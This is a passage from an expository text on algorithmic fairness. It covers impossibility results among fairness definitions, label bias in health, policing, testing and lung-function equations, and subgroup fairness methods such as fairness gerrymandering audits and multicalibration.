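Demographic parity conflicts with the other definitions too. If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have equal average scores. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) analyses the conflict between demographic parity and equal error rates. Yeom and Tschantz had already shown that if two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the gap in their selection rates is $(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(p_a - p_b)$, where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are their base rates. That gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR, in which case the system does no better than random selection. Bargh and colleagues add a graphical method for showing the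 trade-off and apply it to current audits.

They imagine a bank choosing which mortgage applications to examine in detail. A third of the 6,000 applicants with long work experience would repay on time, but only a tenth of the 2,000 younger workers would. In the table, the first figure is for experienced workers and the second is for younger ones.

| Policy | All applicants selected | Repayers selected | Non-repayers selected |
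|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Equalized odds | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| Demographic parity | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |

Under demographic parity, among workers who would not repay, younger ones are two and a half times as likely as experienced ones to pass the first stage. Whether this favours the younger workers depends on whether the later checks stop them from taking on debts they cannot pay.

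A 2025 framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for a test of demographic parity when officials use profiling to choose people to investigate, but does not explicitly mention error rates. Groups can have equal selection rates but unequal error rates, or the reverse, so Bargh and colleagues, of the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, want auditors to look for differences in base rates before interpreting the result. They conclude that an institution that must satisfy both demographic parity and equal error rates has to select at random if base rates differ. Random selection is workable for spot checks on benefit claims, but a bank that chose borrowers this way would be ignoring what it knows about who can repay.

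### Tolerating small gaps

One way out is to accept approximate equality. Kleinberg and colleagues considered this as well. If a score meets each of their conditions to within a proportion $\varepsilon$, then either the base rates differ by at most $f(\varepsilon)$, or people with the outcome have an average score of at least $1-f(\varepsilon)$ in both groups, where

$$f(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\!\left(1,\; 3\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{3}{4}\right)$$

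The theorem is strict when equality must be exact, but it becomes much weaker as the tolerance grows. With a tolerance of 1%, $f$ is about 0.105. If two groups' base rates differ by 12 points, as in ProPublica's file, the score would have to be nearly perfect, with reoffenders averaging at least 89.5%. With a tolerance of 5%, $f$ is about 0.32, so the stated limit excludes nothing unless base rates differ by more than 32 points.

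Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, explored this space and argued that many institutions would accept a gap of about 5 percentage points. They first looked at false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy. If base rates differ by $g$ and the institution tolerates gaps of up to $\gamma$ in each measure, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that qualify is

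$$\frac{4\gamma}{g} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{g^2}$$

provided that $g$ is at least $2\gamma$. For base rates of 50% and 30% and a tolerance of 5 points, the share is 75%. That sounds generous, but half of those pairs belong to tools that do no better than guessing.

Bell and colleagues found no such formula when they replaced accuracy with predictive value, and had a computer count the possible combinations. Raising the tolerance from zero to 10 points increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. The count was highest when both base rates were near 50%, and it was higher for more accurate tools.

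In the worked example, letting the predictive value and each error rate differ by up to 5 points between groups does not by itself make the definitions compatible. Suppose the predictive value is 62.5% for group A and 57.5% for group B, and the false negative rates are 42.5% and 37.5%. The false positive rates are then 34.5% and 19.8%, a gap of about 15 points. With the same predictive values, the gap falls to about 4 points if the tool flags far fewer people, identifying 20% of reoffenders in group A and 25% in group B. But it then misses 400 of group A's 500 reoffenders and 225 of group B's 300.

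This helps to explain why Bell and colleagues also found that approximate fairness is often easier when an institution can select only a few people. They attribute the finding to accuracy, since a well-calibrated tool makes fewer mistakes among its top-ranked cases. Selecting few people also keeps every group's false positive rate low and false negative rate high, which limits how many percentage points can separate the groups. False positive rates of 12% and 8% meet the tolerance, yet people in the first group are one and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

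Bell and colleagues then tested 32 combinations of outcome and group on real data about exams, loans, diabetes and US households. For each, they asked whether any list of people, with 30% of its entries wrong, could keep all three gaps within the tolerance. They found such a list in 29 cases, including predicting travel time by race, where base rates differed by almost 21 points. They found none for the Ukrainian exam, where the outcome occurred for 10.7% of male students and 4.3% of female students. A small gap in points can therefore still be an obstacle when the outcome is rare.

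The computer built these lists using the recorded outcomes, which no institution has when it makes a decision. The experiment therefore shows that a fair selection exists, but Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model could find it from the information available. They also prove that dividing people by race and sex together gives a gap in base rates at least as wide as dividing them by race alone. Solutions generally become rarer as an institution tries to protect smaller subgroups.

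### Separating the score from the decision

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the conflict by requiring the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it, which use the same cut-off for everyone, to have equal error rates across groups. They prove that a calibrated score can produce a given set of decisions at cut-off $c$ if and only if, in each group, the share of people with the outcome is at least $c$ among those flagged and less than $c$ among those not flagged.

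The tool in the worked example fails this test if the developer equalises both error rates at 40%. Only 39% of flagged people in group B would reoffend, while 40% of unflagged people in group A would, so no single cut-off could separate flagged from unflagged people. Suppose instead that better information allowed a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
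|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 100 | 140 |
| Score given to flagged people | 75% | 56% |
| Not flagged, reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Not flagged, do not reoffend | 400 | 560 |
| Score given to the others | 33% | 18% |

Each score matches the share of people with that score who reoffend, and a 50% cut-off flags exactly the right people. The theorem still holds, because the scores of people who do not reoffend average 42% in group A and 25% in group B. Predictive parity also fails, because flagged people have a 75% risk of reoffending in one group and a 56% risk in the other.

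Reich and Vijaykumar reworked the COMPAS scores in this way and removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender, using a US survey to predict who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility bills. In the simulation, they compared people educated beyond secondary school with everyone else and equalised only the chance that a creditworthy person gets a loan.

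| Method | Creditworthy people approved, more / less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 79.5% / 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated score with equal approval of creditworthy people | 72.7% / 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate score without sensitive information | 60.3% / 51.8% | 0.591 |

Requiring equality raised the lender's loss by 3%, and some creditworthy people with more education no longer got loans. Also requiring calibration did not increase the loss further. Leaving out sensitive information, a common precaution, was worse for the lender and for creditworthy people in both groups.

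The method has other drawbacks. It changes some people's scores at random, so two people with the same record may get different scores. It also works only if the decision-maker applies a known cut-off and nothing else. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* cites the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in the Loomis case as a reason to doubt that a judge could properly act that way. A judge who also considered a defendant's file could bring back the unequal errors.

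### Deferring cases and adding chance

A system can also pass some cases to a person instead of deciding them. In models by Madras and colleagues and by Canetti and colleagues, the system decides only a set of cases in which the groups have equal base rates, so the definitions no longer conflict. In the worked example, the tool might identify 400 people in group A with an 80% risk and pass their cases to a person. Of the remaining 600 people in group A, 180 would reoffend, a base rate of 30%, the same as group B's.

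However, all 400 people who wait for a human decision come from group A, and the wait itself may lengthen their time in jail. The theorem still applies when a person decides their cases, because it covers the human and automated decisions taken together.

A developer can satisfy calibration and one of the two balance conditions by replacing randomly chosen scores with less informative ones. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss et al., 2017) shows how to do this by withholding information about some members of the group whose outcomes are easier to predict. Suppose that 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend, and that risk scores are calibrated in both groups. If reoffenders' scores average 70% in group A and 60% in group B, non-reoffenders' scores must average 30% and 17%. The developer picks half of group A at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate of 50%. The scores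 stay calibrated, and reoffenders' scores now average 60% in both groups.

But group A's non-reoffenders now have an average score of 40% instead of 30%, so the gap between them and group B's non-reoffenders grows from 13 points to 23. This is levelling down, because nobody in group B is better off. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* objects that no group would prefer the result to the original scores. The method also discards information the institution already holds and treats similar members of group A differently by chance.

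### Whether the conflict depends on trusting the records

Friedler and colleagues claimed in the 2021 version of their taxonomy that the impossibility result holds only under "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG), because error rates and calibration both rely on recorded outcomes. They added that the exception for equal base rates is one way to express "we're all equal" (WAE).

The claim is right about what an audit can establish, but too broad as a statement about the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about where the outcomes come from, so their algebra applies to true outcomes as well as recorded ones. Suppose two groups reoffend at the same rate, but biased records show different rates. A tool could satisfy every definition when checked against the true outcomes, but it would fail at least one when checked against the records, unless it predicted the records perfectly.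 If the true rates also differ, rejecting the biased records does not remove the conflict.

The factual reading of WAE therefore matters more than the rejection of WYSIWYG. The moral reading does not make the definitions compatible, because deciding to treat groups as equal does not change their base rates. It may give an institution a reason to prefer demographic parity, but the institution must still give up something else to achieve it.

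### What the theorems leave open

One measure can improve without another getting worse. If better data raised the predictive value in the worked example from 60% to 80% and cut the false negative rate from 40% to 20%, the false positive rate would fall from 40% to 20% in group A and from 17% to 9% in group B. Every measure would improve for both groups, and the gap between their false positive rates would halve. A strict trade-off arises only when an institution can no longer improve its predictions.

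The theorems also do not settle which definition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately made no recommendation. Nothing in the theorems shows that any particular gap was unavoidable, although ProPublica's headline called bias in risk scores mathematically inevitable. With the base rates in ProPublica's file, a tool with a predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 38% for both races would have had false positive rates of 42% and 26%. That 16-point gap is smaller than the 21 points ProPublica found, and the 20-point gap in false negative rates would have disappeared. Whether anyone could have built such a tool depends on Broward County's data and cannot be determined from the algebra.

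## Whether the data measure what the decision is about

The impossibility theorems cannot show whether an institution's records are accurate. A second measurement can help if it is closer than the first to what the decision is about. Researchers have compared the two kinds of measurement in studies of medical need, crime, academic ability, lung disease and hiring.

### A score that predicted cost instead of need

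The best-documented failure is the algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to its inputs, target and scores, and to the medical records of the people scored, which outside researchers rarely get. The hospital they worked with automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk for the extra care, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

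The team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm's target was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The researchers tested calibration by race against both cost and health. The scores were well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients cost \$5,147 and white patients \$4,995, and in the top 5% the figures were \$35,541 and \$34,059. An auditor who checked the scores against that target would have passed them, even though they were miscalibrated for health at every level.

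The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost \$1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

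The rise in the Black share of chosen patients from 17.7% to 46.5% comes from a simulation, though Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute it to a closer measure of need. The simulation replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used each patient's actual number of conditions, which cannot be known in advance. When the researchers who ran the simulation trained new models on different targets, still without race, the change was smaller.

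| Target of the model | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, but healthier, more expensive patients, most of them white, would lose places. Doctors' judgement did much less to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores.

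This is strong evidence against assuming that spending accurately records need ("what you see is what you get", or WYSIWYG). It does not support assuming that the groups have equal needs ("we're all equal", or WAE) either, because Black patients averaged 1.9 chronic conditions and white patients 1.2. Black patients made up about 12% of the records, so demographic parity would have given them about 12% of the places, fewer than the biased algorithm gave them.

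The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the prediction target to combine health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out, the researchers and the company were still working to build such changes into the product.

### How to test a measurement

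The error in the health algorithm was found because the hospital had a second measure of illness. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, propose a more systematic check, borrowed from the social sciences. They ask first whether a measurement is reliable, meaning it gives similar answers when repeated, and then whether it is valid, meaning it captures the concept it is meant to measure. They divide validity into seven parts, and the right-hand column below applies each to the hospital's data.

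| Type of validity | Question | Spending as a measure of medical need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people usually cost more |
| Content | Does it cover the whole construct? | No, it misses illness that nobody treated |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | Broadly, but not when one compares races |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid picking up other things? | No, it also reflects access to care |
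| Predictive | Does it predict what the construct should predict? | Partly, but a model of health finds more chronic illness |
| Hypothesis | Do known facts about the construct show up in it? | Faintly: Black patients had 58% more conditions but only 12% higher costs |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients miss out on care |

A developer who asked only the first question would have kept the cost measure, as much of the industry did. The number of chronic conditions also has weaknesses as a measure. It counts mild arthritis the same as heart failure, and it misses conditions that no doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, so the count may understate how much sicker they were.

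Content validity also depends on agreeing on what is being measured. The hospital assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra care, but some of them may be too ill for it to help. If "need" means how much a patient would benefit, neither spending nor a count of illnesses measures it directly.

### Arrests as a record of offending

Arrest data pose the same problem for risk scores such as COMPAS, because arrests depend partly on where police look. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, note that a defendant's number of previous offences can also reflect plea bargaining, since pleading guilty is more likely to shorten a sentence than arguing innocence.

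Nobody has a complete list of crimes to compare with arrests, but surveys give an independent estimate. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, while arrests were concentrated in poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac then ran a predictive policing algorithm on the arrest records. Following its predictions would have meant targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. For drug offences, this supports the factual reading of WAE, though people may not answer survey questions about illegal drugs honestly.

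For serious violent crime, however, the evidence favours WYSIWYG. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, Beck (2021) compared arrests with victims' descriptions of their attackers. For rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault, he found no statistically significant difference between the racial make-up of the offenders and that of the people arrested. This supports Corbett-Davies and Goel's advice to predict arrests for violent crime where possible.

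The comparison is limited because victims can misjudge an attacker's race, and because a match in overall shares does not show that police are equally likely to catch any given offender in each group. It also does not validate the COMPAS figures, since ProPublica's main analysis included drug arrests. Its base rates therefore mix offences for which arrests seem a fair guide to offending with offences for which they do not. A court could reasonably trust a score for violence but not one for reoffending in general.

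### Test questions that work differently by group

Friedler and colleagues used the SAT as an example of structural bias, but the evidence for that bias is disputed. Researchers test for differential item functioning by matching students from two groups who have the same overall score and checking whether one group does worse on a particular question. If the matched students are equally able, a difference suggests that the question measures something besides ability.

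Freedle (2003), in *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias*, reported that Black students tended to do worse than matched white students on easy verbal questions and better on hard ones. He suggested that easy questions use everyday words whose meanings vary between communities, while hard questions use rarer words that students learn at school. He proposed an additional score based on the hard questions alone. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which developed the SAT, criticized his methods and conclusion. Santelices and Wilson (2010), in *Unfair Treatment?*, repeated the analysis on newer data after addressing some of the criticisms, and again found that verbal questions worked differently for Black and white students.

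This finding counts against WYSIWYG for individual questions, but it cannot show how much of the gap in total scores is due to bias. The method matches students by their score on the test itself, so it would not detect a bias that lowered one group's results on every question equally. Applying a finding about verbal questions to the gap in mathematics would also be a mistake.

College grades offer a check on test scores. Anne Cleary's 1968 study of three colleges found that the SAT predicted Black students' grades about as well as white students' at two of them, and overestimated Black students' grades at the third. If the test had understated Black students' ability, they would probably have earned better grades than it predicted. Her result therefore favours WYSIWYG, provided that grades are a sound measure of ability. They may not be, since a student who faces hostile teachers or works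 long hours to pay the fees may earn lower grades than her ability warrants.

### Race adjustment in lung-function tests

Researchers do not agree on what a correct lung test measurement would be. A patient blows into a spirometer, and the clinic compares the amount of air with the amount expected from a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height. For decades, clinics also adjusted for race. According to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, older formulas multiplied the expected value by 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients. The Global Lung Function Initiative's 2012 equations replaced these fixed factors with values for each racial group, but still gave lower expected values for Black patients. In 2022 the initiative published a race-neutral equation, which is in effect a weighted average across the groups.

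Suppose the older equations predict that a Black man will blow 3.5 litres in one second and a white man of the same age and height will blow 4.0, while the new one predicts 3.75 for both. After the switch, a Black man who still blows 2.6 litres goes from 74% of the predicted value to 69%. Below 70% he may be disqualified from firefighting, but if he is a veteran, his disability rating could rise from 10% to 30%. A white veteran who still blows 2.8 litres goes from 70% to 75%, and his rating could fall from 30% to 10%.

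Diao and colleagues (2024) projected these effects for the United States, using data on 369,077 people. They estimated that the new equation could change the following classifications:

| Classification | People affected |
|---|---|
| Whether a person has impaired breathing | 12.5 million |
| Medical impairment rating | 8.2 million |
| Eligibility for certain jobs | 2.3 million |
| Severity of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 2.1 million |
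| Military disability compensation | 413,000 |

Findings of lung impairment without airway obstruction would rise by 141% among Black people (about 2.3 million more findings) and fall by 69% among white people (about 5.4 million fewer). Hispanic people would have about 1.4 million fewer. Annual disability payments might rise by more than \$1 billion for Black veterans and fall by \$0.5 billion for white veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs disputed these estimates and expected a smaller effect, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* (2024).

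More diagnoses can help patients who are ill. *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis* (Chang, Burkle and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,533 children, found that the new equation identified reduced lung function in two to four times as many Black children with asthma or its symptoms. But a worse result can keep a patient from getting treatment. *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) cites research suggesting that surgeons might be less willing to remove lung cancers from Black patients whose results the new equation lowers.

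Accuracy does not show which equation is right. Diao and colleagues found that both equations predicted symptoms, hospital use, new disease and death about equally well. Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for breathlessness and chest scans in *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea*. These results remove one argument for the adjustment, but Diao and colleagues' measure of accuracy averages over every possible cut-off, so it cannot show where to draw the line between healthy and ill.

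Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, looked instead at what happened to reclassified patients. If the new equation was detecting real disease, these patients' lung function should have declined faster than that of healthy patients. The table gives the average yearly decline in the amount of air patients blew out in one second.

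| Result under the old and new equations | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal under both | 1.59% | 1.97% |
| Reclassified | 2.06% (normal to abnormal) | 1.82% (abnormal to normal) |
| Abnormal under both | 1.89% | 2.45% |

Reclassified Black patients declined much like patients with abnormal lungs, while reclassified white patients declined much like those with normal lungs. This evidence is weaker than Vyas and Levy suggest when they call it reassuring, because only 110 Black patients changed category on this measure and the differences were not statistically significant. A second measure, the total amount of air blown out, showed no such pattern among Black patients.

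Race adjustment fits neither worldview neatly. It compares each patient with healthy people of the same race, so it treats equal ranks within groups as equal health, much as Feldman and colleagues' repair treats equal ranks as equal merit. This is close to WAE, but it may have hidden illness in the group that such repairs usually aim to help. If polluted air or poverty has lowered a group's average lung function, the adjustment counts the damage as normal. The race-neutral equation judges the measured litres by the same standard for patients of every race, which is consistent with WYSIWYG. Earlier research cited by Vyas and colleagues supports this approach, since low lung function carried similar risks of death across races.

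At least eight clinical algorithms have dropped race since 2020, but many clinics have not switched to the new versions. Veterans Affairs quickly adopted a race-neutral kidney test in 2021 but paused its switch to a race-neutral lung equation, citing the need for more evidence on disability payments and cancer surgery. Vyas and Levy point out that kidney equations can be checked against a gold standard, while lung function has none. In a survey of 66 clinicians, most of them probably at academic centres, about half said their laboratories had adopted the new lung equation.

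### When a fairness rule can repair biased labels

Sometimes an institution suspects that its records are biased but has nothing better to train on. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can then bring a model's predictions closer to the truth, even though they match the records less well.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 college applicants, half with strong files and half with weak ones. In both groups, 450 of the 500 strong applicants and 50 of the 500 weak ones would succeed. The records for group A are correct, but those for group B list a random half of the successes as failures. Only 225 of group B's strong applicants and 25 of its weak ones then appear as successes.

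A model that maximises accuracy on these records admits anyone with a better than even chance of recorded success. It admits the strong applicants from group A and nobody from group B, so its decisions are correct for 90% of group A but only 50% of group B. Equal opportunity requires the model to admit the same share of recorded successes from each group. The best way to do this is to admit the strong applicants from both groups, which captures 90% of the recorded successes in each. The model's decisions are then correct for 90% of group B as well.

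This works because the errors struck at random, so the successes that remain in the records are a fair sample of all the successes. The recorded failures are not, because, like defendants with no new arrest, they include people whom the records misclassify. If $p$ is the true base rate and $\nu$ is the share of successes recorded as failures, then

$$\text{recorded FPR} = \frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR} + p\,\nu\,\text{TPR}}{(1-p) + p\,\nu}$$

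In the example, the correct rule has an actual false positive rate of 10% in both groups, but the recorded rate for group B is 37%. A college that enforced equalized odds on these records would abandon the correct rule because the rule seemed to favour group B. Equal opportunity can therefore be useful to someone who believes WAE and distrusts the records, although the 2021 taxonomy would place it under WYSIWYG.

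The conditions are demanding. The most accurate rule must satisfy equal opportunity, as it does here because the groups are alike. The disadvantaged group must not be too large or its records too biased. If group B were nine times as large, the model could fit the records best under the constraint by admitting nobody from either group. The errors also must not fall mainly on one kind of qualified applicant, such as parents.

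### Hiring data with a known answer

Real hiring records rarely show whether two groups of applicants were equally qualified. Audit studies avoid this problem by sending employers fictitious résumés that are comparable except for one trait. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from an audit study in which researchers had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants, aged 29 to 31, and 14% of the older ones, aged 49 and over. The "we're all equal" (WAE) assumption was true by design, so the gap reflected how employers treated the applicants rather than differences in their qualifications.

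The team trained models to imitate the employers' decisions and used each to select the top 16% of applicants. As a common precaution, the team equalised the groups in the training data by deleting older applicants without callbacks until both age groups had the same callback rate. Measured against the employers' decisions, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) then appeared to favour older applicants slightly, with a false positive rate 3.1 percentage points higher for them than for younger ones.

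The researchers then corrected the test data by estimating how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback. They used the estimates to choose which younger applicants should lose a callback and which older ones should gain one, until the callback rates were equal. Measured against the corrected labels, the same method favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points with the random forest and by 9.5 points with a neural network, the latter being the gap of about 10% that the paper stresses. The groups had appeared equal partly because the original labels counted qualified older applicants as people whom employers had been right to reject, as in the formula above.

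Repairing the training data as well cut the random forest's gap to 1.7 points but made it slightly worse at ranking applicants. The repaired labels are estimates, however, and Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of how well any applicant would have done the job. The printed procedure also gives callbacks to the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, although the reasoning behind it implies that they should go to those with the largest. If that is more than a misprint, the exact sizes of the gaps are unreliable.

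The results support WAE for these applicants and are evidence against WYSIWYG for employers' callbacks, but they do not show that real applicants of different ages are equally qualified. To imitate ordinary hiring data, the team resampled the résumés so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers rewarded. The neural network now favoured older applicants by 11 points when judged by the employers' decisions, but younger applicants by 27 points when judged by the repaired labels.

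## Whether fairness between groups reaches the subgroups within them

Equal results for women and men, and for Black and white people, can hide extreme differences between combinations of sex and race. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) called this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to secure a result. In a version of their example, an employer has 400 applicants and selects every Black man, every white woman and nobody else.

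| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by sex and by race would both find demographic parity. If half of the applicants in each cell were qualified, the employer would also satisfy equalized odds for each sex and each race, because it would select half of the qualified people and half of the unqualified people in each group. A model trained to be accurate and to treat each sex and each race equally can produce a similar pattern without anyone intending it.

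### What equality by sex and by race leaves open

Milder versions of the pattern pass the same audits. If the four cells are the same size, and each sex and each race has the selection rate $m$, the rates in the cells must take this form:

$$\text{Black men} = \text{white women} = m + i, \qquad \text{Black women} = \text{white men} = m - i$$

Statisticians call $i$ an interaction because it is the part of the effect of sex that depends on race. Separate checks on sex and race do not limit it, except that every rate must be between zero and 100%. If the employer selected 10% of applicants overall, two cells could have a rate of 20% and the other two a rate of zero.

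The same arithmetic applies to ability. Suppose that each subgroup has 100 people, and that 60 of the Black men, 40 of the Black women, 40 of the white men and 60 of the white women are ready for a course. Half of each sex and half of each race are ready, so "we're all equal" (WAE) holds for sex and for race, but it fails for their combinations. Anyone who uses WAE to justify equal rates in all four subgroups has to assume it for the subgroups themselves. That assumption is stronger, and it also implies equality between the sexes and between the races.

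Extending WAE from groups to subgroups is often reasonable. On the factual reading, it would be an odd coincidence if women were better prepared than men in one race and worse prepared in the other by amounts that cancelled out. On the moral reading, someone who thinks that neither sex nor race should keep a person from getting a place has the same reason to object when the combination of the two does.

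### Counting the people affected

Kearns and colleagues proposed to check a large collection of subgroups, $\mathcal{G}$, instead of a few broad groups. For a subgroup $g$, let $\alpha(g)$ be its share of the population and $\beta(g)$ the gap between its selection rate and the rate for everyone. A system meets their standard if

$$\alpha(g) \times \beta(g) \le \gamma \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } \mathcal{G}$$

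where $\gamma$ is the tolerance. A second version compares false positive rates, and there $\alpha(g)$ counts only the members who do not have the outcome. In the employer's case, each cell holds 25% of the applicants and has a gap of 50 points, so each scores 0.125.

Multiplying the score by the population size gives the number of selections a subgroup gains or loses compared with selection at the overall rate. The table shows three subgroups in a population of 10,000, from which an institution selects 5,000 people.

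| Share of population | Members | Gap | Score | Selections lost | Gap that chance would typically produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50 points | 0.005 | 50 | 5 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5 points | 0.005 | 50 | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1 point | 0.005 | 50 | 0.5 points |

With a tolerance of 0.005, all three subgroups pass, even though the institution rejected every member of the smallest one, cutting their chance of selection from 50% to zero. The measure gives 50 lost selections the same weight whether they are spread over 100 people or 5,000.

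Kearns and colleagues used the weighting because nobody can estimate a gap reliably from a handful of people. That reason does not apply to the excluded 1%, whose gap is ten times what chance would typically produce, as the last column shows. The weighting therefore allows a disparity that the data clearly establish.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

An auditor can define 59,049 groups from ten yes-or-no traits by specifying some of the traits and ignoring the others. Checking each group soon becomes impractical as the number of traits grows, and Kearns and colleagues proved that no shortcut is certain to work.

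Their proof connects auditing to prediction. Suppose that a system selects half of everybody, and that one subgroup has a higher rate. An observer who guesses "selected" for members of that subgroup and "rejected" for everyone else will be right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\,\alpha\beta$$

In the employer's case, guessing that only Black men get the job is right for 300 of the 400 applicants, or 75%. Finding an unfair subgroup is therefore much the same task as finding a rule that predicts the decisions from protected traits better than a coin toss. Computer scientists call this task weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions, no method can find such a rule in a reasonable time on every data set where one exists, even if the subgroups are simple combinations of traits.

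Ordinary machine learning methods can often find unfair subgroups in real data, so an auditor can use them to search. Any gap the search finds is present in the data, but finding none doesn't rule one out, because the method may have missed it. The auditor needs only people's protected traits, the decisions and, for error rates, the outcomes, so a regulator could run the search without seeing the rest of a company's data.

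Kearns and colleagues train a fairer model using two opposing programs, a Learner and an Auditor. The Learner trains the most accurate model it can. The Auditor finds the subgroup with the highest score, and the Learner trains again with a penalty for that subgroup's gap. The Auditor then checks the average of all the models so far, and the process repeats for thousands of rounds. The final system makes each decision with a model picked at random from those rounds, so two identical people can receive different decisions.

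The first test used records of 1,994 US communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime. The most accurate model misclassified about 12% of communities and had an unfairness score of 0.025. Removing all the unfairness the Auditor could detect raised the error rate to about 21%, compared with 30% for predicting low crime everywhere.

*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested whether fairness has to be enforced on subgroups directly, or whether equalising false positive rates for each protected trait separately is enough to protect them. It compared the two approaches on four data sets.

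| Data set | Records | Protected features | Effect on subgroups of equalising each trait separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Reduced unfairness, but by less than the subgroup method |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Reduced unfairness almost as much as the subgroup method |
| Adult (income) | 2,021 | 3 | Reduced unfairness, but by less than the subgroup method |
| Student | 396 | 5 | No consistent effect |

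On the crime data, the subgroup method cut the unfairness score from 0.026 to under 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup making up 10% of the population, the largest possible gap fell from 26 points to less than 5. For a subgroup making up 1%, however, the gap could still be almost 50 points.

The experiments show that fairness by single traits often fails to reach subgroups, but they are weaker evidence that the remedy would work in practice. Kearns and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same records, and a model can fit chance patterns in a small subgroup's records without treating its future members any better. On the income data, the process had not stabilized after about 180,000 rounds. Stopping early can also change which groups the model mislabels more often. On the crime data, the original model wrongly labelled mostly white communities as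 violent more often than mostly Black ones. By the seventh round this had reversed, and the gaps nearly vanished only after many more rounds.

### Multicalibration

Calibration also has a subgroup version, called multicalibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) begins with a case like the redlining example, in which a lender gives everyone in a poor community the same low score. Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated, within a tolerance $\alpha$, for every subgroup in a chosen collection, including subgroups that overlap.

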